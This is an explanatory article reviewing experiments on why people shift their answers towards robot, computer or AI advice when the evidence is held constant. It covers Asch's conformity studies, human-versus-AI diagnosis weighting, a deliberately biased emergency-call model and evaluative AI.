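# Why people follow a robot's or AI system's opinion when the facts are the same

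## What it means to follow an opinion when the facts are the same

People often change an answer after learning the opinion of a robot, computer program or chatbot, even when that opinion comes with no new facts about the question. Psychologists and robotics researchers study this as a form of social influence, using methods that date back to experiments on groups of students in the 1950s.

Suppose a person and a robot look at the same picture of a figure standing in a wide empty field, and each chooses whether "free" or "lonely" describes it better. The person picks "free" and the robot picks "lonely". The robot gives no reason and points out no detail the person had missed, but the person looks again and switches to "lonely". In *Humans Conform to Robots*, Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018) used a similar situation in a laboratory game, where a player and three small robots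 each chose the drawing that best matched a word and no drawing was obviously the right one.

The picture stayed the same between the person's two answers. The person learned only what the robot had chosen, which is a fact about the robot and bears on the picture only if the robot is a reasonably good judge of pictures. The robot is an agent, meaning any robot, program or chatbot that gives a person an answer. The person's switch is an instance of conformity, meaning a change in one's answer or behaviour to match someone else's. Some psychologists use "conformity" only for yielding to group pressure, but Salomons and colleagues use the wider sense, which doesn't specify a motive.

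### Facts and opinions

A factual statement is a claim that someone can check against the world, such as a measurement or a report of a symptom. An opinion is a judgement about what the facts imply, or about what is better or right. A recommendation is an opinion offered as advice on which option to choose.

Gaudiello, Zibetti and colleagues (2015), in *Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance*, drew a similar distinction with household examples. Someone might ask a domestic robot which of two baskets of tomatoes is heavier, and a robot with force sensors can settle that. The same person might ask whether to pack a cap or water sandals in a child's swimming bag. Sensors can't settle that question because the robot would need to know how people behave at swimming pools, and it can at best give an answer that suits the occasion. A person may well trust the robot's answer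 to the first question but not the second.

Fact and opinion are not always easy to separate. If someone estimates by eye that a stick is 12 cm long, a ruler could prove them wrong, but a listener without a ruler can only decide how far to trust them. In a diagnosis of measles, the fever and rash are facts, and measles is a conclusion drawn from them that a blood test may later confirm. Moral judgments are harder to settle by measurement than either of these, because two people can agree on every detail of what someone did and still disagree about whether it was wrong.

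For the study of influence, how a claim is worded matters less than whether the listener can check it in time. In *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers*, Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021) give the example of a robot that advises customers on investments or patients on healthy habits. The customer has to decide long before finding out how the investment performs.

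### Three ways to hold the facts constant

If an agent gives an opinion and new information together, a changed answer is weak evidence that the person followed the opinion, because the information alone may have caused the change. Experimenters address this problem in three ways.

Researchers can change who appears to give an answer while keeping the answer the same. Zonca and colleagues had 75 people estimate lengths on a touch screen and then see a partner's estimate of the same length. One group of 25 believed the partner was another participant in a neighbouring room, another that it was the humanoid robot iCub, and another that it was a computer. In fact, the same algorithm produced the partner's estimates for all three groups. The partner stayed out of sight during the task, and nobody received feedback on accuracy. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from what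 people believed about the partner, with the small reservation that only the robot group had met its partner beforehand. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes earlier studies that used the same idea, in which readers thought better or worse of a literary passage depending on which author's name was attached to it.

Changing who gives the opinion cannot show how people would have answered without one, because every group still hears an opinion. To find that out, the experimenter gives everyone the same evidence but gives only some people the agent's opinion. For example, two groups of doctors might read the same patient's notes, with a program's proposed diagnosis added at the end for one group. The difference between the groups' answers is the effect of the diagnosis. Even with the same notes, the two groups may notice different facts, because a doctor who has seen the word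 "measles" may go back and look more closely at the description of the rash.

People can also study the evidence and answer before learning the agent's opinion, as in the picture game. Researchers then compare each person's second answer with their first. But people sometimes change their minds on a second look without prompting, so Salomons and colleagues gave a control group the same chance to revise without showing them the robots' choices.

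### Evidence and approval

The psychologist Solomon Asch provided the classic demonstration that other people's answers can sway a person who has all the facts in view. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes the procedure. A male college student joined a group that seemed to consist of other volunteers. Each person in turn called out which of three lines on one card matched the single line on another, with the student answering next to last. Everyone else was working for the experimenter, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer, choosing a line that was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches.

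In Asch's line-matching experiment, 37 students in a control group wrote their answers down privately. Of these, 35 made no mistakes, and the group's error rate was 0.7%. Another 123 students faced a majority that unanimously gave the wrong answer in 12 rounds, and 36.8% of the students' answers in those rounds were wrong. Nearly two thirds were still correct, although writers often cite the 36.8% figure as proof that people follow the crowd. Of the 123 students, 29 never gave the majority's answer, and only six gave it all 12 times. Asch concluded that the lines had influenced the students' answers more than the majority had.

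Asch found that students erred 3.6% of the time against a single opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, after which extra opponents added little. A person who consults a chatbot also usually faces one agent, but the 3.6% figure comes from a task that almost nobody gets wrong alone. People are much less sure of their own answers when the question is hard, so a single agent may sway them more.

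Students who gave the same wrong answer had different reasons for it. In interviews afterwards, some said they had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others were right. Some had not wanted to spoil the experimenter's results. Others took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves and tried to hide it.

In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard named the two main kinds of reason in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence is influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence is influence to meet another's expectations, which in practice means following others to gain approval or avoid standing out. A student who thinks the others saw better calls out the same number as one who fears they will laugh.

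To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard repeated the line task under different social conditions with 101 students. Students who sat face to face with three confederates made 7.08 conforming errors on average, while those who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button made 5.92. When the experimenters told button-pressing students that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, the average rose to 12.47, although the lines and the false majority were the same. Seven of the 15 students in that condition mentioned a sense of obligation to the others.

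People judging alone make almost no errors, but students behind the partitions still made some. Deutsch and Gerard attribute these errors to informational influence, though they admit that many students had not grasped that their answers were anonymous, so some social pressure probably remained. *The Many Varieties of Conformity*, a textbook chapter, associates informational influence with private acceptance, a real change of mind, and normative influence with public compliance, a change in what one says aloud. It adds that the two influences usually work together, and that some psychologists doubt whether anyone can separate them completely.

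Asch's result with lines also holds for opinions. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when correct answers earned money. They then asked the same kind of group political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, and found a conformity rate of 38%. They also describe an early study by Richard Crutchfield, who asked people whether a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Only 19% of those who answered alone agreed, compared with 58% of those who first saw a fictitious majority agree, though neither group had learned more about free speech than the other.

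In an early example, Deutsch and Gerard imagined a person who judges which of two lines is longer and then learns that a trusted measuring instrument disagrees. They wrote that the person might well give way, but that one could hardly call this normative influence, "except in the most indirect sense". On this view, a person may defer to a machine as a source of evidence but has no reason to seek its approval.

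Forty years later a group at Stanford University argued that this underrates how people treat computers. Their claim, known as "computers are social actors", is that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers" even though they know that the machines do not warrant it (Nass and Moon, 2000, *Machines and Mindlessness*). In a supporting experiment on conformity, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996, *Can computers be teammates?*) had 56 students rank 12 items by their usefulness for survival in a desert, exchange views with a computer that ranked them differently, and rank them again. The computer gave everyone the same information. Students who believed that they would share the computer's evaluation moved closer to its ranking than students who expected to be judged alone. Putting student and computer on the same "blue team" had no effect. So the relationship affected students'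 rankings even though the information was the same, as a social account predicts, but a shared evaluation is also a practical reason to seek agreement.

Support for the broader claim, that people treat computers socially, is mixed. In one of its founding experiments, people rated a computer tutor more kindly when they entered the rating on that same computer than when they used another one next door, as if to spare its feelings. The average ratings were 5.6 and 4.5. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people, compared with 20 in the original comparison, and both averages were 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people may treat a technology socially only while it is new. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a paper on how people talk to the language models behind chatbots, predicts that the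 claim will still hold for these models because they are recent and give richer social cues than desktop computers did. The failed replication is a reason to test that prediction separately for each kind of agent.

### Measuring the shift

In Asch's task a person either gives the majority's answer or does not. Where an agent and a person choose between options, researchers can likewise report a switch rate, the share of trials in which the person drops a first choice for the agent's. Numerical answers allow something finer. In the judge-advisor design a person answers, sees advice, and then gives a final answer. The influence index is the distance the person moved, divided by the distance to the advice:

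influence index = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a person estimates that a line is 10 cm long, sees an agent's estimate of 12 cm, and settles on 10.7 cm. The person has moved 0.7 cm of the 2 cm between the two estimates, so the index is 0.35. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means they adopted it. The index is undefined when the advice equals the person's first estimate. An average can also hide differences between people, since a mean of 0.35 could come from everyone moving about a third of the way or from 35% of the group adopting the advice and the rest ignoring it.

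Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, used this measure with 30 students. They guessed the dates of 15 historical events, saw another student's guess for each, and guessed again, with a bonus for accuracy. The mean weight given to the advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students gave it less than half the weight. Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own answer but see only the other person's conclusion.

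Judge-advisor experiments all ask people for a first answer before showing them advice, which may also reduce the advice's influence. When Deutsch and Gerard had anonymous students write each judgement on an erasable pad before seeing the others' answers, conforming errors fell from 5.92 to 3.90. When students signed a sheet for the experimenter, errors fell to 1.38. Someone who hears a chatbot's opinion before forming their own has no earlier answer to defend, and may follow it more than these experiments suggest.

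Following an opinion can be reasonable. Deutsch and Gerard were not surprised that people treat the judgements of competent others as evidence, and in Yaniv's studies, using advice made people's final answers more accurate, though they gained less than they could have. In his sample question, a student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and an adviser guesses 1830. The correct date is 1869. A student who moves 27% of the way towards the adviser's guess, the average amount, ends up at 1885 and cuts the error from 36 years to 16. A student who moves halfway gets within two years of the correct date, because the two guesses were wrong in opposite directions.

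A high influence index alone is therefore not evidence of gullibility. Over-reliance is accepting an agent's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting the agent's answer when it is right and one's own is wrong. To identify either, the experimenter has to know the correct answer. That is easy for the date of a canal, but there may be no correct answer to which word best suits a picture. In that case, whether it made sense for the person to switch depends on what reasons there were to think the robot was a good judge of such things.

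## The same answer from a person, a robot or a computer

People usually have some idea of how well a robot, a computer or another person will do a task before they see any answers. Two experiments tested how much that idea matters by changing only who seemed to give the answer. People gave the most weight to a robot in the experiment with length estimates, but more weight to humans than to AI in the one with medical diagnoses.

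### Estimating lengths with a human, a robot or a computer

In the length experiment by Zonca and colleagues, the supposed partner was another participant, the robot iCub or a computer, depending on the group. On each of 66 trials, two red dots flashed one after the other, 8 to 16 cm apart, and the participant touched the screen to mark off the same distance. The partner's estimate then appeared, and the participant could choose any final answer between the two estimates. The same algorithm generated all three partners' estimates, drawing them at random from a bell curve centred on the correct length, with a standard deviation of 1.52 cm. It sometimes redrew an estimate that fell within half a centimetre of the participant's, so that participants usually had some disagreement to respond to.

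People moved statistically significantly further towards the robot than towards the computer or the human, but the small difference between the computer and the human was not significant. The start and end figures in the table below come from straight lines fitted to each group's answers over the 66 trials, and the ratings are out of 10.

| Supposed partner | Mean influence index | At the start | At the end | Rating of own accuracy | Rating of partner's accuracy |
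|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| iCub robot | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Computer | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 6.3 | 5.5 |

The gap was widest at the start, when participants had seen no answers and had little to go on but their beliefs about people, robots and computers. At that point, the robot group followed its partner about 0.15 more than the human group did, and by the end the difference had shrunk to 0.09. The gap narrowed mostly because the human and computer groups gradually followed their partners a little more. The robot group followed its partner slightly less, but that could easily be chance. Participants never learned the correct lengths, so they could judge the partner only by comparing its answers with their own. The description of the partner still made a difference after 66 such comparisons.

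People seem to have interpreted a large disagreement on the first trial differently depending on their partner. Zonca and colleagues split each group in half by how far apart the two estimates were on that trial. Among people who began with a large disagreement, the robot's average influence over the whole session was about 0.16 higher than the human's and 0.15 higher than the computer's. Among those who began with a small one, the differences were 0.08 and 0.02, and neither was significant. The researchers suggest that people who disagreed with the robot doubted themselves, while those who disagreed with a human or a computer doubted their partner. This would be an example of a prior belief shaping how people read new evidence, but each half-group had only 12 or 13 members, so the finding needs repeating.

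All three groups gave their partner's estimates too little weight. The partner's average error was 10% of the length, while the participants' own was 20% or 21%. If the two sets of errors were unbiased and unrelated, participants would have done best by moving about 80% of the way from their own estimate to the partner's. On the same assumptions, a person who always moved 35% of the way, the average for the robot group, would have a typical error of about 13%, compared with 10% for someone who simply copied the partner. Participants couldn't have known this, but even someone who thought the partner was only as good as themselves should have moved halfway. Every group's average was well below that.

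Participants also rated their own accuracy above the partner's, although the partner's errors were half as large. When the partner's estimate was far from their own, they moved their estimate a smaller share of the way towards it, as if they took the disagreement as a sign of the partner's error rather than their own.

The ratings only partly support the idea that people followed the robot because they thought it was more accurate. Its average rating was 0.7 points above the other partners', but the differences were not significant, and a comparison of groups of 25 could easily fail to detect a real difference of that size. In the robot and computer groups, people who rated the partner more highly relative to themselves followed it more, but there was no such link in the human group. Zonca and colleagues take the lack of a link as a sign of normative influence, since participants expected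 the partner to see their final answers and may have moved towards another person's answer out of courtesy. However, courtesy would normally increase a partner's influence, and the human partner had the least influence.

The design also doesn't show whether the robot's extra influence came from beliefs about robots in general or from the way iCub introduced itself. Before the task, iCub turned to each participant in its group, waved and greeted them aloud, followed their face with its gaze and said that the two of them would play a game. It then leaned towards a tablet and pointed at the screen. These participants had seen a machine that could apparently see and point, whereas the human group never met its partner and the computer group learned nothing about how the computer worked. The data also came from two earlier studies, one with human partners and one with robots, so the groups may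 have differed in unplanned ways.

### Diagnoses from human and AI clinicians

In the length experiment, people had to guess how accurate their partner was. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) instead stated the accuracy of every source. They recruited 60 people in the United States to play an assistant physician whose patient had either appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis, an inflammation of the lower bowel. Participants saw one symptom and between one and three earlier diagnoses, each from a "human clinician" or an "AI clinician". They were told that the symptom and every clinician pointed to the right disease 66.7% of the time, and that each clinician had received independent information about the patient. Participants then chose a disease and stated their confidence, from 50% to 100%. Each person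 judged 52 cases and earned small bonuses for correct diagnoses and well-judged confidence.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how to combine such clues. A clue that is right two times out of three doubles the odds of the disease it points to, whoever provides it. Suppose the two diseases are equally likely at first, and two clues point to S while one points to A. One clue for S and the clue for A cancel out, which leaves odds of 2 to 1 for S, or a probability of 67%. If two clues remain after cancelling, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%, and if three remain, they are 8 to 1, or 89%.

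To see how people actually combined the clues, Zhong and colleagues adapted a model from Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber (2016), in *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making*. It works with the logarithm of the odds, so that clues add up instead of multiplying, and it gives each kind of clue its own weight:

log odds of A = b + (own weight × own evidence) + (human weight × human evidence) + (AI weight × AI evidence)

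The "own evidence" is the symptom. A clue for A counts as +0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, and a clue for S as −0.693. The intercept b measures any general lean towards A. Someone who followed Bayes' theorem exactly would have an intercept of 0 and three weights of 1. A weight above 1 means that a person treats a clue as stronger than it is, and a weight below 1 means that they treat it as weaker.

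The estimated weights were 1.41 for the participant's own symptom, 1.00 for human advice and 0.87 for AI advice, with an intercept of 0.14. People therefore gave human advice about the right weight under Bayes' theorem, gave AI advice somewhat less and gave their own symptom too much.

Take a case in which the symptom and a human clinician point to S and an AI clinician points to A. The correct probability of S is 67%. Putting the estimated weights into the model gives:

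log odds of A = 0.14 − (1.41 × 0.693) − (1.00 × 0.693) + (0.87 × 0.693) = −0.93

That corresponds to odds of about 2.5 to 1 for S, or a probability of 72%. If the two clinicians swap opinions, so that the AI agrees with the symptom and the human disagrees, the correct answer is still 67%, but the model gives 68%. The swap therefore changes a typical person's confidence by about four percentage points.

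The effect was larger in some of the choices themselves. Participants went with their symptom in 84% of cases when only human clinicians supported it and in 78% when only AI clinicians did. The gap was widest when the evidence was evenly balanced, for example when the symptom and one clinician pointed one way and two clinicians of the other kind pointed the other way. In these cases, participants followed the symptom 69% of the time when humans supported it and 57% when AI did. When the evidence was strongest, the figure was 89% for both, probably because almost everyone was already choosing the likelier disease.

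In a second study, Zhong and colleagues varied the accuracy of the sources. Fifty people judged 72 cases with advice from three clinicians of one kind, human or AI, and one of the other kind, who either agreed or disagreed with the three. Participants saw a bar chart of each source's accuracy in that case. This time human and AI advice had the same weight, 0.30, and the participants' own symptom had a weight of 0.72. When the group of three was more accurate than the single clinician, people followed it in 75% of cases, whether it was human or AI. When it was less accurate, they followed it in 32% of cases if it was human and 31% if it was AI.

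The preference for humans had disappeared, but people were also using all the evidence poorly. In one case, three AI clinicians, each 65% accurate, pointed to S, while a human clinician and the symptom, each 55% accurate, pointed to A. The correct probability of S is 81%. The fitted model gives about 54%, partly because people again leaned slightly towards A. Overall, participants picked the more likely disease 68% of the time, both when its probability was 56% and when it was 99%.

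Zhong and colleagues suggest that keeping track of so many accuracies overloaded people, and that the bar charts drew attention to competence and away from whether a clinician was human. Both are possible, but the study can't distinguish between them. When advice has so little effect overall, a modest preference for one kind of adviser is also harder to detect.

### Giving advice too little weight

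Yaniv's students moved only about a quarter of the way towards another student's guess about a historical date. People are similarly cautious when the value of each piece of evidence is much clearer. In an experiment by Schöbel and colleagues, 40 students judged which of two urns a set of balls had come from. They knew the colour of one ball, which they were to imagine having drawn themselves, and which urn earlier players had chosen after drawing their own. In a model where the two weights had to add up to 2, students gave an average weight of 0.78 to the other players' choices and 1.22 to their own ball. When the evidence was evenly balanced, they chose the urn their own ball suggested about 80% of the time. Some of this may be sensible, since an earlier player could have drawn the wrong conclusion from a ball. But Schöbel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Georg Weizsäcker of many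 such experiments, which found that people often give their own information too much weight.

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) found something similar with AI advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (DGP means "data-generating process", here the hidden way the AI reaches its answers), they showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then labelled the person "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. An answer counted as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. Participants' first answers were correct 61.8% of the time and their final answers 66.2%. The AI was correct 76.3% of the time, so most people would have done better by just adopting its answer.

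People didn't always adjust too little, however. When they thought it 40% to 50% likely that someone was over 21 and the AI disagreed, they raised their estimate by only about 8 percentage points on average. For a starting estimate of 45%, Bayes' theorem gives about 69%, based on the AI's known error rates and assuming that its mistakes are unrelated to the person's own. But people who were almost sure that someone was under 21, with an average estimate of 2.5%, moved to 32% when the AI disagreed, while Bayes' theorem gives only about 7%. Perhaps they had overstated their confidence at first and took the disagreement as a reason to lower it.

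This pattern is a problem for models like the one that Zhong and colleagues used. A model that adds fixed amounts to the log odds predicts small movements in probability near 0% and 100% and larger ones in the middle. Kovach and colleagues found that a flexible version of such a model captured 42% of the predictable variation in average answers. A simpler rule, in which people move a bit more than halfway from their own answer towards 50% if the AI contradicts them and otherwise keep their answer, captured 91%. So a weight of 1.00 for human advice may not mean that people follow Bayes' theorem. The comparison between human and AI advice is less vulnerable to this problem, since Zhong and colleagues applied the same formula to both.

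Expertise doesn't necessarily prevent people from misjudging AI advice. Kovach and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which professional radiologists received AI predictions with their X-rays and on average performed no better. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own. In the face experiment, people gave the AI more weight if they thought it was more accurate, and less if they were more confident in their own first answers.

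### Why the two experiments disagree

The two experiments conflict less than they first seem to. The AI clinicians were only labels on a medical record, so their closest match in the length experiment is the unseen computer, not iCub. The computer had slightly more influence than the human partner, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The main result to explain is the robot's greater influence, and no participant in the medical study met a robot.

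The experiments also differed in how much people had to guess about accuracy. A person who has no information about a partner's accuracy may well guess that a machine with cameras and precise movements is good at measuring. In the first medical study, all the clinicians had the same stated accuracy, which left much less room for a favourable guess about the AI. People may also expect humans to be better at diagnosis. Zonca and colleagues warn that their result could change for tasks that need social skills, such as moral judgement.

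Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, tested the effect of the task directly. They asked 436 people in the United States to date paintings, recognise cities from photographs, detect sarcasm in online posts or guess incomes from census data. After answering, each person saw advice beside either a human or a computer icon. The advice and its stated accuracy of 80% were the same with either icon. The advice was an average of answers from about 50 earlier participants, with some random changes.

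In a study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, the preferred adviser changed with the task. People adjusted their answers more often for AI than for human advice on paintings (52% against 46% of the time), cities (55% against 48%) and incomes (48% against 42%), but less often on sarcasm (34% against 40%). Participants also expected, on average, that an AI would do better than an average person at the first three tasks and worse at sarcasm. When people did adjust their answers, they moved by similar amounts for both advisers. The label could therefore mainly affect whether people use the advice, and have less effect on how far they move.

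The label made almost no difference to dermatologists in one experiment. Vodrahalli and colleagues also asked 37 dermatologists whether to biopsy skin lesions and gave them advice from a real AI model, again labelled as coming from a human or an AI. The dermatologists adjusted their answers 29.8% of the time when the advice was labelled human and 29.7% when it was labelled AI. More experienced dermatologists were less likely to adjust. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also point out that doctors usually get human advice from a trusted colleague, not an anonymous source.

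People can also prefer one kind of adviser without following it more. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation to charity with a human adviser or a language model, or had no adviser. On average, the human advisers suggested £35.90 and the model suggested £36.70, although the researchers had not arranged for the amounts to be similar. Final donations did not differ between the three groups. Only 64% of those with a human adviser believed that they had talked to a human, but the donation result was the same when the researchers looked only at those people.

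### Approval or doubt about the stated accuracy

Zhong and colleagues interpret the extra weight people give to human advice as normative influence. They reason that a person who cares only about being right should treat two equally accurate advisers alike, so any extra weight must have a social source. They also conclude that AI and humans have similar informational influence, but they acknowledge that the test behind this conclusion could rule out only a large difference.

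Normative influence works through another's expectations, and it is hard to see whose expectations could have mattered in the medical task. The clinicians were fictional and couldn't learn what the participant decided or react to it. Zhong and colleagues reply that people can absorb social norms so thoroughly that they follow them without any pressure. That may be true, but an extra weight alone can't establish it. The symptom had by far the highest weight, 1.41, although it was no more accurate than the clinicians, and a wish for approval can't explain that.

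A simpler explanation is that participants slightly doubted the AI's stated accuracy. A small doubt would be enough, because in the model, giving a weight of 0.87 to a clinician who is right 66.7% of the time is the same as giving full weight to one who is right 64.6% of the time. On this reading, people preferred human advice because they thought it was slightly better evidence, so their preference was a case of informational influence.

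People discount stated accuracy figures. In the face experiment by Kovach and colleagues, half the participants learned at the outset that the AI was right about 76% of the time. At the end, they estimated that it had been right 68% of the time on average, while those who had received no figure estimated 67%. The information also made little difference to how people revised their answers. The results of Vodrahalli and colleagues support the same conclusion, because a general wish for human approval would not explain why people preferred the AI's advice on paintings and the human's on sarcasm. However, this evidence is weakened by a repeat of the painting task with a stated accuracy of 65% or 95%, in which people's beliefs about whether the AI or humans were better no longer predicted their use of the advice in the same way.

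Participants may also have doubted that the AI clinicians were independent. Zhong and colleagues mention that people might see several AIs as a single entity. Someone who assumes that two AI clinicians run on the same software will treat their agreement as little more than one opinion, whatever they are told. That could help explain why, in the evenly balanced cases, participants were more willing to go against two AIs than against two humans.

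Schöbel and colleagues, who first proposed the model, faced the same difficulty in a version of the medical task with 40 students. They told participants that a medical director and an ordinary assistant physician were equally accurate, but the director's diagnoses still had a weight of 1.12 and the assistant's 0.85. When one assistant's diagnosis contradicted the symptom, 70% of participants kept to the symptom, compared with 37.5% when the director's did. Schöbel and colleagues attribute this to authority, which they regard as a form of normative influence, but they allow that people may follow a director for other reasons, such as the director's responsibility for the assistants' decisions. Participants may also have assumed that the director was really the better doctor.

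A stronger test of normative influence changes a social factor but keeps the adviser's accuracy the same. Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity*, did this with 60 people who tried to remember where a dot had appeared. Each participant worked with four simulated partners, one at a time. Two were introduced as humans and two as computers. The participant and partner took turns revising their answers after seeing each other's. One partner of each kind readily revised its answers towards the participant's, and the other hardly changed its answers.

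Mahmoodi and colleagues found that when participants believed their partner was human, they moved further towards the partner's answer the more the partner had just moved towards theirs. This effect did not appear with computer partners. Participants did not rate the accommodating human as more accurate than the stubborn one, so they seem to have been returning a favour, not just trying to be accurate. With both kinds of partner, people also moved further when they were less sure of their own answer, as informational influence would predict.

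This supports the claim that humans exert a normative influence that computers lack, at least when the partners respond to each other. It does not show that such influence caused the difference in the medical task, where the clinicians gave a diagnosis but never reacted to anything. A more direct test would be to ask participants how accurate they think each clinician is and whether they think several AI clinicians would make the same mistakes. If the preference for human advice disappeared among people who considered human and AI clinicians equally accurate and equally independent, doubt about the AI clinicians would explain it better than a wish for approval.

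## The same evidence with and without a recommendation

Other experiments test the effect of the verdict itself by showing everyone the same evidence but only some people the verdict. In several of them, the verdict shifted people's decisions towards it whether it was right or wrong, so their decisions didn't necessarily improve.

### Recommendations and flags in emergencies

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of wording an AI system's output. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Every call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The summaries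 described the man as white or African-American, and some also indicated that he was Muslim. The researchers assigned these details at random, so different participants read about the same emergency with the man's identity changed.

One group of 210 people decided without AI. The others saw the output of a language model, which came in two versions. One version suggested the police equally often whatever the man's race or religion. The researchers had trained the other on just 2,000 short example sentences to suggest the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants saw the output as a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag, which read "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". When the model suggested medical help, the recommendation group saw a recommendation to send it and the flag group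 saw no flag.

The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A figure of 1 means the man's race or religion made no difference to the odds, and a higher figure means participants were more likely to call the police when the man was African-American or Muslim.

| Participants | Comparison | No AI | Biased recommendations | Biased flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | African-American or white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
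| Clinicians | Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts | African-American or white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts | Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four figures for biased recommendations differ significantly from 1. If participants called the police for 40% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they did so for about 51% of African-American men in the same situations. Clinicians were about as susceptible as non-experts. The unbiased model produced no significant disparity in either format.

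Adam and colleagues tested each group separately, which doesn't establish that recommendations and flags differed. A rough comparison based on the published confidence intervals suggests that chance is unlikely to explain the difference for Muslim men. The evidence is weaker for African-American men, especially among clinicians. The researchers also warn that participants may have had prejudices that the experiment didn't trigger, because the summaries stated race and religion outright instead of hinting at them through a name or a voice.

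### Whether the flag carried the same information

Flags seem to have prevented the bias from spreading mainly because people paid little attention to them. When the biased model recommended calling the police, the odds of a participant doing so rose by a factor of 2.82 for clinicians and 3.82 for non-experts. Its flags had no detectable effect on either group, with odds ratios of 0.87 for clinicians and 0.99 for non-experts. The unbiased model's recommendations had odds ratios of 2.74 for clinicians and 2.87 for non-experts. Its flags had a smaller effect on clinicians (1.57) and no significant effect on non-experts (1.18). A format that weakens bad advice may weaken good advice too. The study measured disparities, not whether decisions were correct, so it can't show which format would do more good overall.

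Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians ignored the biased flags because the model behind them favoured calling the police more often, which may have seemed unreasonable. But clinicians who received the same model's suggestions as recommendations followed them.

In principle, the two formats carried the same information, since a flag appeared exactly when the model would have recommended calling the police. A flag is also an opinion, because "risk of violence" is a judgement based on the details of a call. But someone who sees a flag still has to decide whether the risk is large enough to justify calling the police, whereas a recommendation implies that it is. The instruction to call the police if the man might turn violent reduces this difference but doesn't eliminate it.

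The formats differed more when the model favoured medical help, because people in the recommendation groups saw explicit advice to send it, while people in the flag groups saw no message and had to work out what that meant. The odds ratios for recommendations therefore compare advice to call the police with advice to send medical help, while those for flags compare a warning with no message. Recommendations would look stronger even if a flag and a recommendation to call the police influenced people equally. A fairer test would also tell people in the flag groups when the model rated the risk of violence as low.

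### Hiding the prediction

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, came closer to varying only the prediction. They asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, based on six features such as age and location. One group saw a model's prediction and how strongly each feature counted for or against it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third saw the evidence for and against each of the three price levels, also without a prediction. Participants didn't know that the model was wrong about half of the houses.

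The last column of the table below gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probabilities people state and what turns out to be true. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

| What people saw | Agreed with a wrong prediction | Disagreed with a correct prediction | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| Same evidence, prediction hidden | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
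| Evidence for all three prices, no prediction | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

Showing the prediction raised agreement with it by about 20 percentage points when it was wrong, which increased over-reliance, and by 23 points when it was correct, which reduced under-reliance. The Brier scores of the first two groups did not differ significantly.

Even here, people who couldn't see the verdict also didn't know which price the evidence was about. In a follow-up, 95 people explained their choices. Those who couldn't see the prediction often ignored the evidence and relied on the house's features and their own knowledge. This suggests that people needed the prediction partly to make sense of the evidence.

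The third group didn't have this problem, since each set of evidence was matched to its own price. Its Brier score was significantly better than the other two groups' scores, and all three groups took about 18 minutes.

### Evaluative AI

The third group's display was a version of "evaluative AI", an alternative to recommendations that Miller proposed in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always gives an answer and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and tells you what counts for and against it, but hardly ever gives an opinion. In a survey during one of Miller's talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

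Miller illustrates the idea with a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool highlights the three most likely of seven possible conditions. A doctor who suspects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, can select it and see that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. The doctor can then examine the other options in the same way before deciding.

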